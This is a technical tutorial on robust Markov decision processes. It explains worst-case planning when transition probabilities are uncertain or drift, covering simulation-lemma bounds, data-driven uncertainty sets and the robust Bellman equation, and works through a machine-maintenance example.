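# Robust Markov decision processes when the transition model is wrong or drifts

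## Markov decision processes and the cost of a wrong transition model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s, often for inventory problems, and it is now used in health care, transport, manufacturing and economics. It also underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. In an ordinary MDP, the planner is assumed to know the probability of each outcome of each action. In a robust MDP, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in a given set, and judges each plan by its result under the worst-case probabilities in that set.

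Accounting for errors in the transition model is worth the extra work because the best policy can change when the transition probabilities change slightly, and in practice those probabilities are estimates. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) identifies estimation error as a limiting factor in applying MDPs.

### States, actions and values

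At each step the world is in one of finitely many states s. The planner picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The table of all these probabilities is the transition kernel. Its entries for one state and one action form a row, and each row sums to one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

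A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can be randomised; a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The discount factor γ < 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step. The expected run is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, often called the effective horizon, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards.

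The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ], with the sum over next states s'.

In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. The planner can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side computed from it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". It implies that the planner can act optimally without memory or randomness, which is not always true for robust planners.

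### A machine to run or to service

Take a factory machine with a discount factor of 0.9 and one unknown number, the probability p that a run breaks it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | run | 1 | Broken with probability p, otherwise Working |
| Working | service | 0.75 | Working |
| Broken | repair | 0 | Working with probability 0.5, otherwise Broken |

Suppose the owner runs the machine whenever it works. Half of all repairs succeed, so V(Broken) = 0.9 × [0.5 V(Working) + 0.5 V(Broken)], and a broken machine is worth about 82% of a working one. The equation for the other state is

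V(Working) = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) V(Working) + p V(Broken)],

and substituting gives V(Working) = 1/(0.1 + 0.1636p). That comes to 8.59 at p = 0.1 and 6.71 at p = 0.3. An owner who services at every step collects 0.75 for ever, which is worth 7.5 whatever p may be. The two policies tie at a p of about 0.204. Below that running is better, above it servicing is.

If the planner believes that p is 0.1 when it is actually 0.3, solving the Bellman equation yields the policy "run" and a forecast of 8.59, but the owner gets 6.71. The forecast is too high by 1.89, while the choice of policy loses only 0.79, because servicing the machine would have returned 7.5. If the planner instead believes that p is 0.3 when it is 0.1, the planner services the machine and the owner gets exactly the forecast return of 7.5. The loss relative to running is larger, at 1.09, but the owner's accounts would not reveal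 it because the return matches the forecast.

### How a small error grows with the horizon

With a general kernel many entries may be wrong at once. The usual yardstick is the L1 distance between two rows: the absolute differences in probability, summed over next states. Write P for the true kernel and P₀ for the nominal kernel, the single estimated or simulated kernel that an ordinary planner would treat as true, and suppose that no row of one lies further than ε from the same row of the other. (For the machine ε is 0.4, since 0.2 of probability leaves Working and the same 0.2 arrives at Broken.) Fix a policy, let a be the action it takes in s, and let V and V₀ be its values under P and P₀. The rewards cancel, and adding and subtracting one term gives

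V(s) − V₀(s) = γ Σ [P(s' | s, a) − P₀(s' | s, a)] V₀(s') + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) [V(s') − V₀(s')].

The first sum is the error from a single step. The second is the original gap over again, one step later and discounted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then V₀ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and shifting ε/2 of probability from the best state to the worst moves its average by at most ε/2 times that range. So the largest gap D over all states obeys

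D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. The bound contains the square of the effective horizon. One factor arises because the error recurs at every step, and the other because misplaced probability can land in a state whose whole future is worth less. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the bound by 110. Reward errors have a milder effect, contributing only one factor of the horizon in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states.

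How seriously should one take the bound? For the machine it comes to 18, which is useless, because no policy there can be worth more than 10. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the slack comes from. The derivation above allows the two models to part by a fresh ε/2 of probability at every step, and after enough steps that adds up to more probability than there is. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. At least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ of it survives after t steps, and this leads to

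D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

With this formula, the machine's figure drops to 6.43. The formula is the best possible bound using ε and γ alone, because a two-state example attains it. In that example, one kernel keeps the process in a state with reward 1 forever, while the other moves it with probability ε/2 per step into an absorbing state with reward 0. The older bound is the linear approximation to the newer one near ε = 0, so the growth with the square of the horizon is real for small errors, but it slows once ε is large compared with 1 − γ.

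Even 6.43 is far above the machine's actual gap of 1.89, because Broken is not a dead state. Under the nominal kernel, a broken machine is worth only 1.56 less than a working one, so a single step's error is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.56, or about 0.281. Multiplying this by 6.71, the discounted number of steps the machine actually spends in Working, gives 1.89. The same calculation works in general, and the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses it to write the gap as a discounted sum of one-step errors.

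A kernel error is therefore harmful where it shifts probability between outcomes of very different value in states that the policy often visits, and has almost no effect elsewhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accounts for this in the lemma by replacing the largest row error with an average, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action in the learned model.

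The lemma compares one policy's value under two kernels, but a planner's loss is the difference between two policies' values under the true kernel. Lobel and Parr bound that loss by twice the lemma's figure, to cover the error in valuing the policy the planner chose and the error in valuing the policy it should have chosen. In the machine example, the first error is 1.89 and the second is zero, because the value of servicing does not depend on p. Running looked better than servicing by 1.09 under the nominal kernel, so the loss is 1.89 − 1.09, or about 0.8.

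### Where wrong kernels come from

The most obvious source of error is a shortage of data. Suppose that p is really 0.3 and the owner has a log of ten runs. There is a 0.38 probability that the log contains two breakdowns or fewer, in which case the planner estimates p at 0.2 or less and decides to run. With fifty runs in the log, the probability of the same mistake falls to about 0.08. Every planner who makes this mistake expects more than 7.5 and gets 6.71, while every planner who services gets what he expected, so the only surprises are disappointments. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans whose estimates are too high. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, add that the skewed belief does more harm in sequential problems than in a single decision because it persists through the whole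 planning period.

More data help only if they contain information about the unknown parameter. An owner who always services the machine learns nothing about p. Recht makes a related point about robots in his lecture post *Reticulating Splines*. An expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, so engineers cannot use its measurements to separate the robot's own parameters from the controllers' corrections.

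Simulators introduce a different kind of error, and Recht thinks nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. He cites work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did as well as a more faithful one. Yet two systems that behave almost identically on their own can perform completely differently under feedback control, and a policy trained in simulation tends to fit quirks that the real world lacks. This is consistent with the analysis above, in which the size of an error mattered less than its location. Average accuracy may therefore be a poor basis for certifying a simulator.

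A kernel can also be right when it is estimated and wrong a year later. For example, p may rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as the machine's bearings wear. This is called drift, whereas misspecification is a fixed difference between the nominal kernel and the true one. Drift raises the further question of when the worst case may change. Finally, someone may change the kernel on purpose, for example by overloading the machine so that it breaks more often. Tampering with the gauge that shows whether the machine works is a separate problem because it doesn't change the kernel.

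### Planning against the worst kernel

A robust planner replaces the nominal kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫, the set of kernels to guard against (some papers call it the ambiguity set), and solves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where E is the expectation when the planner follows π and the world follows P. The inner minimum is the robust value of π, the return that π guarantees under every kernel in the set.

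Authors usually describe this as a game. The planner commits to a policy, and then an adversary, also called nature, picks the worst kernel for that policy. Nature represents the worst case and implies no real attacker. Grand-Clément points out that the two sides are unequal, since the planner's policy can react to everything that happens along the way, whereas nature, in this basic version, picks one kernel before the start and keeps it.

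For the machine, let 𝒫 contain every p from 0.1 to 0.3. Always running guarantees 6.71 and always servicing guarantees 7.5, so the robust planner services. Mixing the two does not help. More breakdowns hurt any policy that sometimes runs the machine, so the worst case for every such policy is p = 0.3, where servicing is best. If p turns out to be 0.1, the owner gives up 1.09 by servicing. In the literature, conservatism means making such a sacrifice under plausible kernels to do better under the worst one. But robust planning does not always recommend caution, because the choice depends on where the set ends. If the set stops at p = 0.2, running guarantees 7.53, and the robust planner runs the machine just as the ordinary planner would.

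The machine example is also unusually easy because it has one unknown, whose worst value is obvious. In general, the return contains products of unknown probabilities from successive steps, so it need not be a convex function of the kernel, and standard minimization methods are no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. Grand-Clément gives a proof that for arbitrary uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Most research therefore uses rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities can vary independently across states, or across state-action pairs.

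Researchers have studied uncertain transition probabilities for nearly as long as they have studied MDPs. Silver (1963) did so in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Histories of robust MDPs usually begin with Satia and Lave (1973), whose *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* gave algorithms for a pessimistic planner, who solves the max-min problem, and an optimistic planner, who assumes the most favorable transition probabilities. It also treated a Bayesian planner, who assigns probabilities to the kernels themselves. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each row of the transition matrix by linear inequalities, which they thought suited both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Givan, Leach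 and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, put a lower and an upper bound on every transition probability and reward. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents this interval model as an efficiently solvable special case.

Ou and Bi criticize these early sets because they required heavy computation and captured statistical uncertainty so poorly that the resulting policies could be far too cautious. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui independently developed the modern form, and both versions appeared in journals in 2005. They showed that under rectangularity, repeated Bellman updates still work when each update uses the worst case. They also used sets with a better statistical justification, such as all the kernels that make the observed data reasonably likely. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem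 (2013) use a history of observations to derive a region that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, say 95%, and compute the policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least 95% confidence, the policy performs at least as well as this worst case, because the worst case is a lower bound on its performance whenever the region contains the true kernel.

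## Building the set of transition models to guard against

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's guarantee depends on an uncertainty set that probably contains the true kernel. Enlarging the set makes that more likely but lowers the worst-case value and makes the planner more cautious. The set should therefore be large enough to support the guarantee, but not much larger.

### A nominal row, a distance and a radius

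Most methods build the set one row at a time. For each state and action, the planner takes the nominal row q₀, usually the observed frequencies of the next states, and allows every row q within a radius ρ of q₀. The uncertainty set contains every kernel made of allowed rows. The choice of distance determines which rows the adversary can choose for a given ρ.

| Set | Condition on the row q | Can the adversary use a next state with q₀(s') = 0? |
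|---|---|---|
| Interval | l(s') ≤ q(s') ≤ u(s') for every s' | Yes, wherever u(s') > 0 |
| L1 | Σ ∣q(s') − q₀(s')∣ ≤ ρ | Yes |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Σ q(s') log[q(s') / q₀(s')] ≤ ρ | No |
| Reverse KL (Burg entropy) | Σ q₀(s') log[q₀(s') / q(s')] ≤ ρ | Yes |
| Chi-square, divided by q₀ | Σ [q(s') − q₀(s')]² / q₀(s') ≤ ρ | No |
| Chi-square, divided by q | Σ [q(s') − q₀(s')]² / q(s') ≤ ρ | Yes |
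| Wasserstein | moving probability from q₀ to q costs at most ρ | Yes, more cheaply for nearby states |
| Contamination | q = (1 − ρ)q₀ + ρh, for any row h | Yes |

In an interval set, the adversary raises the probabilities of the worst states to their upper limits until the row sums to one. Many entries can reach their limits at once, which is one reason interval sets tend to produce cautious policies. An L1 set instead limits the total change across the row to ρ, so the adversary moves ρ/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst one. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so the same set has radius ρ/2 in papers that use total variation.

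A KL set limits ratios of probabilities. The adversary can make a rare outcome several times more likely with only a small increase in the divergence, and can remove an observed outcome, but cannot raise a probability from zero. With reverse KL, the adversary can introduce new outcomes but cannot remove observed ones. The two chi-square distances differ in the same way, so "a chi-square set" is ambiguous unless it is clear which distribution is in the denominator.

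Ou and Bi give the general rule behind these differences. KL, chi-square and L1 distances all have the form Σ q₀(s') φ(q(s')/q₀(s')), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. When q₀(s') is zero and q(s') is a positive number a, the term is defined as a times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. For L1, φ(t) is |t − 1| and the limit is 1, so a new transition with probability a adds only a to the distance. For KL, φ(t) is t log t − t + 1, which grows faster than linearly, so any new transition makes the distance infinite.

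The Wasserstein distance between q₀ and q is the minimum of Σ c(i, j) Γ(i, j) over all tables Γ of non-negative numbers whose row sums are q₀ and whose column sums are q. Here c(i, j) is the distance between states i and j, and Γ(i, j) is the probability moved from i to j. Suppose the machine also had a Worn state at distance 0.2 from Working, with Broken at distance 1. A radius of 0.05 would let the adversary move a probability of 0.25 from Working to Worn, but only 0.05 from Working to Broken. This is sensible if small errors in the model usually lead to similar states, but the radius is meaningless if the distances between states are arbitrary.

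The contamination model, which comes from robust statistics, applies the nominal row with probability 1 − ρ at each step and otherwise lets the adversary pick the next state. The worst expected next value is therefore (1 − ρ) Σ q₀(s')V(s') + ρ min V, and every nominal outcome keeps at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its probability. Ou and Bi also describe a set by Osogami (2012) that instead limits how much a probability can rise. No probability may exceed 1/α times its nominal value, for a chosen α below one, so the adversary can make nominally possible outcomes more likely but cannot add outcomes that the nominal model rules out.

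No shape is best for every problem, because the harm from an error in a row depends on the values of the next states. Russel and colleagues (2019) found that limiting the largest change in any entry is likely to work better than an L1 limit when only a few states have non-zero value.

### Transitions that never appeared in the data

Suppose the owner's log contains ten runs and no breakdowns, which happens with probability 0.35 when p = 0.1. The nominal breakdown probability is then zero, and a KL set of any radius contains only p = 0, because it can only rescale the nominal probability. The robust value of running is 10, the highest return possible, while the true return is 8.59. The L1 set derived in the next part reaches p = 0.43 for the same log, and a planner using it services the machine.

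The adversary should not always have access to every state, because many transitions with nominal probability zero really are impossible. A warehouse robot cannot cross the building in one step, and a planner who lets the adversary move it anywhere is guarding against something that cannot happen. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) avoids this by requiring that transitions with nominal probability zero keep probability zero in the L1 set. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, similarly treat transitions missing from the data as impossible in their experiments, to make L1 sets less conservative. The restriction is safe if the planner knows from the design of the system which next states are possible. If the planner takes the list from the log alone, the L1 set can exclude transitions that are possible but were never logged,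 as the KL set does.

A planner who wants a KL set but doubts the zero probabilities in the nominal row can change that row. Adding one imaginary breakdown and one imaginary success to the ten clean runs raises the nominal p from 0 to 1/12, and the adversary can then raise it further. An untried action has no frequencies to adjust, so without outside knowledge the planner can justify only the interval [0, 1] for each of the action's transition probabilities.

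Removing a transition can matter as much as adding one. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) discusses goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually return to base". Whether a policy meets such a goal may depend on which transitions exist. If the interval for a transition's probability includes zero and positive values, the adversary can remove the transition and change the graph of the process. Planners who know the possible next states in advance can prevent this by replacing a lower limit of zero with a small positive number.

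### Why coverage gives a guarantee

The argument behind the 95% guarantee of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem works for any set 𝒫 that captures the true kernel P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Write R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under kernel P. Whenever P* is in 𝒫, every policy π satisfies

R(π, P*) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

so the true return is at least the robust value with probability at least 1 − δ.

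If P* is in 𝒫, the inequality holds for all policies at once, including the one the planner picks after seeing the data. This protects the bound from the optimizer's curse.

To get a radius from data, suppose that n independent transitions from one state and action produced the frequencies q₀, and that there are S possible next states. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a frequency strays from its probability: for any fixed group of next states, the frequency differs from the true probability by t or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The L1 distance between the two rows is twice the largest such gap over all groups of states. A distance of ρ or more therefore requires a gap of at least ρ/2 in some group. There are 2^S − 2 groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, so

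Pr(L1 distance ≥ ρ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nρ²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the radius

ρ = √[(2/n) log((2^S − 2)/δ)].

Weissman and colleagues published inequalities of this kind in 2003, and they became the standard way to choose the size of an L1 set. When several rows are unknown, the planner divides δ among them so that the probability of any true row falling outside its set is still at most δ. Other distances need their own inequalities. For a Wasserstein set, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (2023) calculates the radius from the sample size and the confidence level, assuming that extreme outcomes become exponentially rare. This assumption always holds when the state space is finite.

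### How many runs before the owner should run the machine?

For the machine, S is 2 and only the row for running is unknown. At δ = 0.05 the radius is √(2 log 40 / n), or about 2.72/√n. The worst case adds half the radius to the breakdown probability.

| Runs | Breakdowns | L1 radius | Worst p | Guaranteed return from running | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 7.22 | service |
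| 200 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 7.57 | run |
| 400 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 7.85 | run |

The nominal p is 0.1 in every row of the table, so an ordinary planner would always run the machine. The robust planner compares the guaranteed return from running with the return of 7.5 from servicing. It switches from servicing to running when the worst p drops below 0.204, which happens near 170 runs. The 95% figure applies only if the owner fixed the length of the log beforehand. If he recalculates after each run and stops as soon as the answer is "run", each recalculation is another opportunity for an unrepresentative log to mislead him.

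The switching point depends heavily on the inequality. The formula in both Petrik and Russell and Ou and Bi is

ρ = √[(2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ)],

where SA counts the state-action pairs. It divides δ among all of them, including the ones the owner already understands. With the machine's three pairs, the radius at 100 runs rises to 0.33 and the switch moves to about 255 runs. *Safe Learning-Based Control of Stochastic Jump Linear Systems* (2019) derives another L1 radius from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent observations strays from its mean. For the machine at δ = 0.05 this radius is 0.50 after 100 runs. Even after 400 runs the worst p is 0.21, and the planner still services. All three radii are valid, and the smallest valid one is the best for this owner.

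The factor 2^S makes the standard radius too large in models with many states. With 100 possible next states and 100 observations of one row, the radius is 1.20, which lets the adversary move 60% of the probability to wherever it does the most harm. The number of observations needed per row grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the number of rows grows too, so Petrik and Russell estimate that the total data needed grows with about the square of the number of states.

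They also show that the radius is much smaller if the planner knows how the states rank by value. The only groups of states that matter are then the best state, the best two, the best three and so on, so there are about S groups rather than 2^S. In the example with 100 next states, the radius falls from 1.20 to 0.39.

### Why confidence regions are larger than they need to be

A 95% confidence region for the kernel gives a 95% guarantee, but a smaller set can give the same guarantee. The region is larger than necessary partly because of the inequalities used to build it. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every true probability, including p = 0.5, where observed frequencies vary most. With 100 runs and a true p of 0.1, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.03, so Hoeffding's allowance of 0.136 is about 4.5 standard deviations. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial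 distribution, and its upper limit for 10 breakdowns in 100 runs is 0.176, which is low enough that a planner who uses it would already run the machine.

Petrik and Russell identify a deeper reason, which is that a confidence region gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every possible value function, while the planner uses only one of each. Let V̂ be the robust value function of the chosen policy. Suppose that in every state, the worst row in the set gives an average of V̂ no higher than the true row does. Then taking one step under the true kernel and collecting V̂ afterwards is worth at least V̂. The same holds for any number of steps, so in the limit the true value of the policy is at least V̂. In each state, the set only has to contain a row that is at least as bad for this V̂ as the true row, which can itself lie outside the set.

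The machine's owner therefore needs only an upper limit on p, because a machine that breaks less often than expected can only help. Suppose he initially considers all values of p equally likely. After 10 breakdowns in 100 runs, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that p is below 0.162. If the set contains only p = 0.162, then with 95% probability the return from running is at least the 7.90 calculated for that value, even though the true p is almost certainly different.

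Petrik and Russell propose two methods that use such Bayesian calculations. Both start from a prior distribution over kernels, update it with the data, and draw samples from the resulting posterior. The simpler method, BCI (Bayesian credible region), centres an L1 ball on the posterior mean and makes it just large enough to contain the required share of samples. For the machine, with the prior above, the ball reaches a p of about 0.17.

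Their second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), fits the set to the value function. Since the value function itself depends on the set, the method has to go back and forth:

1. Keep a list of value functions that might turn out to be the robust one.
2. For each state, action and listed value function, sort the posterior samples by the average next value they give, and find a level that the true average exceeds with the required probability.
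3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every listed value function, at least one row at or below that level.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls. If the balls are also adequate for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat.

The loop may never stop by itself, in which case the planner can use BCI sets for the state-action pairs that still fail the test.

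In a test with one state, five possible next states and 200 simulated datasets, Petrik and Russell used each method to compute a lower bound on return that should hold 95% of the time. The bounds from the L1 confidence regions and from BCI never failed, so they were lower than necessary. RSVF's bounds were tighter and failed about 5% of the time, as intended. Planning with the mean row gave the closest estimates but no meaningful protection. RSVF also gave tighter bounds than the other robust methods in two complete decision problems, a standard test called RiverSwim and a model of controlling a species' population. But none of the robust methods' bounds failed in either problem, so even RSVF was too cautious.

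This improvement makes the guarantee depend on the prior. A conventional confidence region contains the true kernel in at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that kernel is, whereas the Bayesian guarantee concerns the probability of different kernels given this dataset. An owner whose prior rules out p above 0.15 will get a reassuring bound from almost any log.

### Sets built from shared physical parameters

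Row-by-row sets also discard information when a few physical quantities determine many transition probabilities. Suppose the machine breaks down with probability p on a normal run and exactly 2p on a fast run. If 100 normal runs produce 10 breakdowns, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for p is 0.049 to 0.176. If 100 fast runs produce 20 breakdowns, the interval for 2p is 0.127 to 0.292, so p must lie between 0.063 and 0.146. Using both intervals therefore lowers the worst-case breakdown probability for normal runs from 0.176 to 0.146. The combined range has at least 90% confidence, since each interval may fail 5% of the time.

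Schnitzer and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. Their example is a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of a successful transmission at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The planner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The method pools the data for transitions that have identical formulas, then computes a confidence interval [l, u] for each distinct formula. Each interval gives a constraint l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, and the confidence region is the set of θ values that satisfy all the constraints. If the formulas are right, this region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, and the coverage argument applies as before. The region can also narrow the range of possible probabilities for a transition at a position the rover has never visited.

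The constraints may also contradict each other. If the 100 fast runs had produced 50 breakdowns, they would require p to lie between 0.199 and 0.301, while the normal runs would require it to be below 0.176. No value of p would fit, so the owner would have reason to doubt that the fast setting exactly doubles the risk. Separate intervals would not have revealed this problem. Schnitzer and colleagues show that when the assumed structure is correct, the region is empty with probability at most δ. They therefore treat an empty region as statistical evidence against the structure and return to the separate intervals.

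Shared parameters link different states, which makes exact robust planning NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the exact set with larger sets that are easier to solve, for instance by letting the adversary choose θ separately for each state and action. The guarantee still holds because the larger set contains the true kernel. They added the method to PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, and tested it on models with up to 1.7 million states. With the same data, the method's uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

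Wiesemann's 2026 lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, combine domain knowledge and data in the same way. A structural set contains the kernels that domain knowledge allows, such as those in which two transitions have equal probability. The planner keeps the kernels in this set whose log-likelihood, given the recorded history, is within a threshold of the maximum. The threshold comes from a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are free parameters, so sharing parameters makes the resulting set smaller.

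For a single row, this likelihood region is a reverse-KL ball, because the drop in log-likelihood from q₀ to q is n times the reverse-KL distance. It can therefore include transitions that never appear in the data, unless the structural set excludes them. With 10 breakdowns in 100 runs, the region extends up to p = 0.17. Its coverage is exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and that result assumes the historical policy keeps trying every action in every state, which an owner who always services does not do.

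### Is the radius arbitrary?

One objection to robust planning is that it replaces one doubtful number, the nominal probability, with another, the radius. The machine example partly supports this objection. The results below are from six methods applied to the same log of 10 breakdowns in 100 runs, all at the 95% level.

| Method | Highest p in the set | Guaranteed return from running | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
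| L1, McDiarmid's inequality | 0.35 | 6.3 | service |
| L1, standard inequality | 0.24 | 7.2 | service |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | 0.18 | 7.8 | run |
| Likelihood region | 0.17 | 7.8 | run |
| BCI, uniform prior | 0.17 | 7.9 | run |
| Bayesian upper limit, uniform prior | 0.16 | 7.9 | run |

The table shows that methods disagree on the radius even with δ held fixed, so the usual argument that coverage determines the radius once the planner has chosen δ is only partly convincing. But the disagreement is mostly about how much larger each method makes the set than coverage requires, and a planner can settle it by taking the smallest set whose guarantee he accepts. Coverage is a weaker justification for the radius when the error doesn't come from sampling. A million runs of a simulator will estimate the simulator's breakdown probability precisely, but the resulting tiny radius doesn't account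 for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

The planner can also choose the radius by cross-validation, building sets of several sizes from one part of the log and keeping the radius whose policy does best on the rest. This tests return, which is what the owner cares about. In the machine example, however, it amounts to checking whether the breakdown rate in the held-out runs is above 20.4%, and every radius that leads to the same policy gets the same score. Cross-validation selects for good performance in conditions like those in the log. It cannot score actions that the log lacks, and a radius chosen this way no longer has the 1 − δ guarantee.

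Domain limits are often the best answer when data are not the main source of doubt. If bearing tests show that p cannot exceed 0.2 under permitted loads, the owner can cut the set off there, and running is the robust choice however short the log is. The planner can also solve the problem for a range of radii to find where the policy changes. Around a nominal p of 0.1, it changes at an L1 radius of 0.207, where the worst-case p is about 0.204. The owner can then ask an engineer whether p could plausibly exceed 0.204 instead of having to choose an exact radius.

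An imperfect radius can still be useful. Wiesemann reports a cart-pole experiment, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The ordinary policy balanced the pole for 32.67 seconds per run when it was computed from a good model, but for 4.68 seconds when the model contained estimation errors. With estimation errors, a robust policy balanced the pole for 15.76 seconds, more than three times as long as the ordinary policy.

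### When the true kernel lies outside the set

If the true kernel is outside the set, the guarantee does not apply, but the return does not necessarily fall below the robust value. For example, the owner with 400 runs has a set that ends at p = 0.17, and he runs the machine with a guaranteed return of 7.85. If the true p is 0.02, it is probably outside the set, and he gets 9.68. If it is 0.3, he gets 6.71, which is 1.14 less than the guarantee.

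When the true kernel lies outside the set, the simulation lemma bounds how far the return can fall below the robust value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some kernel in the set is within L1 distance η of the true one in every row, the return is at least the robust value minus γη/(2(1 − γ)²). The possible shortfall is therefore small when η is small. For the machine with p = 0.3, the bound allows a shortfall of 11.9, while the actual shortfall is 1.14, so the bound is again much too pessimistic to use as a forecast.

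The cause of the miss matters more than the bound. Bad luck in sampling causes a miss with probability at most δ, and further data will usually correct it. But δ is calculated on the assumption that the logged transitions are independent draws from the kernel the policy will face. If the owner recorded all 400 runs while the bearings were new and p has since risen to 0.3, the set is still centred near the old value of 0.1. More of the old data would shrink the set further around that value and make the owner more confident in the wrong plan. One remedy is to let the radius grow with the age of the data, though this requires an assumption about how fast the machine can change.

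## Planning when the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action

Given an uncertainty set, the planner has to find the policy with the highest guaranteed return. This is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, but it is usually not much harder than ordinary planning if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently.

### Independent rows

A set 𝒫 of kernels is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of sets 𝒫(s, a), where 𝒫(s, a) contains the allowed rows for state s and action a. The adversary can therefore combine the worst row for one state-action pair with the worst row for any other. Similarly, in a rectangle in the plane, the range of y is the same for every x.

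The machine with p between 0.1 and 0.3 satisfies the definition, because only one row is uncertain. It would still satisfy it if the success probability of a repair were also unknown, say between 0.4 and 0.6, as long as that probability and p could vary independently. Adding a fast setting that breaks the machine with probability 2p would violate the definition, because the row for a normal run would then determine the row for a fast one.

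Treating rows as independent can add kernels that the planner never thought possible. In 2023 course slides from PRISM, a boat must reach a goal near a shallow area with islets. An ordinary move costs 1, while a move out of the shallow area needs human help and costs 40. The five candidate kernels represent still water and a steady current in each of four directions. The rectangular set built from these kernels lets the adversary choose the most damaging current for each position and heading, so the water may flow north if the boat steers one way and east if it steers another. With only ten such pairs, the set can contain 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million. The guarantee remains valid but may be much more pessimistic than necessary.

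### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the planner knows the guaranteed value V(s') of every next state and is considering a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The worst case for the next step is

min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ].

Each term in the sum over actions contains a different row of P. Because the rows are independent, the adversary can minimise each term without affecting the others, and the minimum moves inside the sum:

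Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ q(s') V(s') ].

This is a weighted average of one number per action. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the planner loses nothing by always taking the best action. (If the rows were linked, the adversary might be unable to make every action bad at once, and randomising could then help.) The best guaranteed value for the step is therefore

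(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ q(s') V(s') ].

T is called the robust Bellman operator, and V = TV is the robust Bellman equation. The minimisation over q is called the inner problem. If every 𝒫(s, a) contains a single row, there is nothing to minimise and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

The equation has exactly one solution because T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer together. To prove this, take value functions V and W that differ by at most d in any state. The entries of a row q sum to one, so Σ q(s')V(s') ≤ Σ q(s')W(s') + d for every q. The inequality survives taking the minimum over q on both sides. Multiplying by γ, adding the reward and taking the maximum over actions then gives

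(TV)(s) ≤ (TW)(s) + γd.

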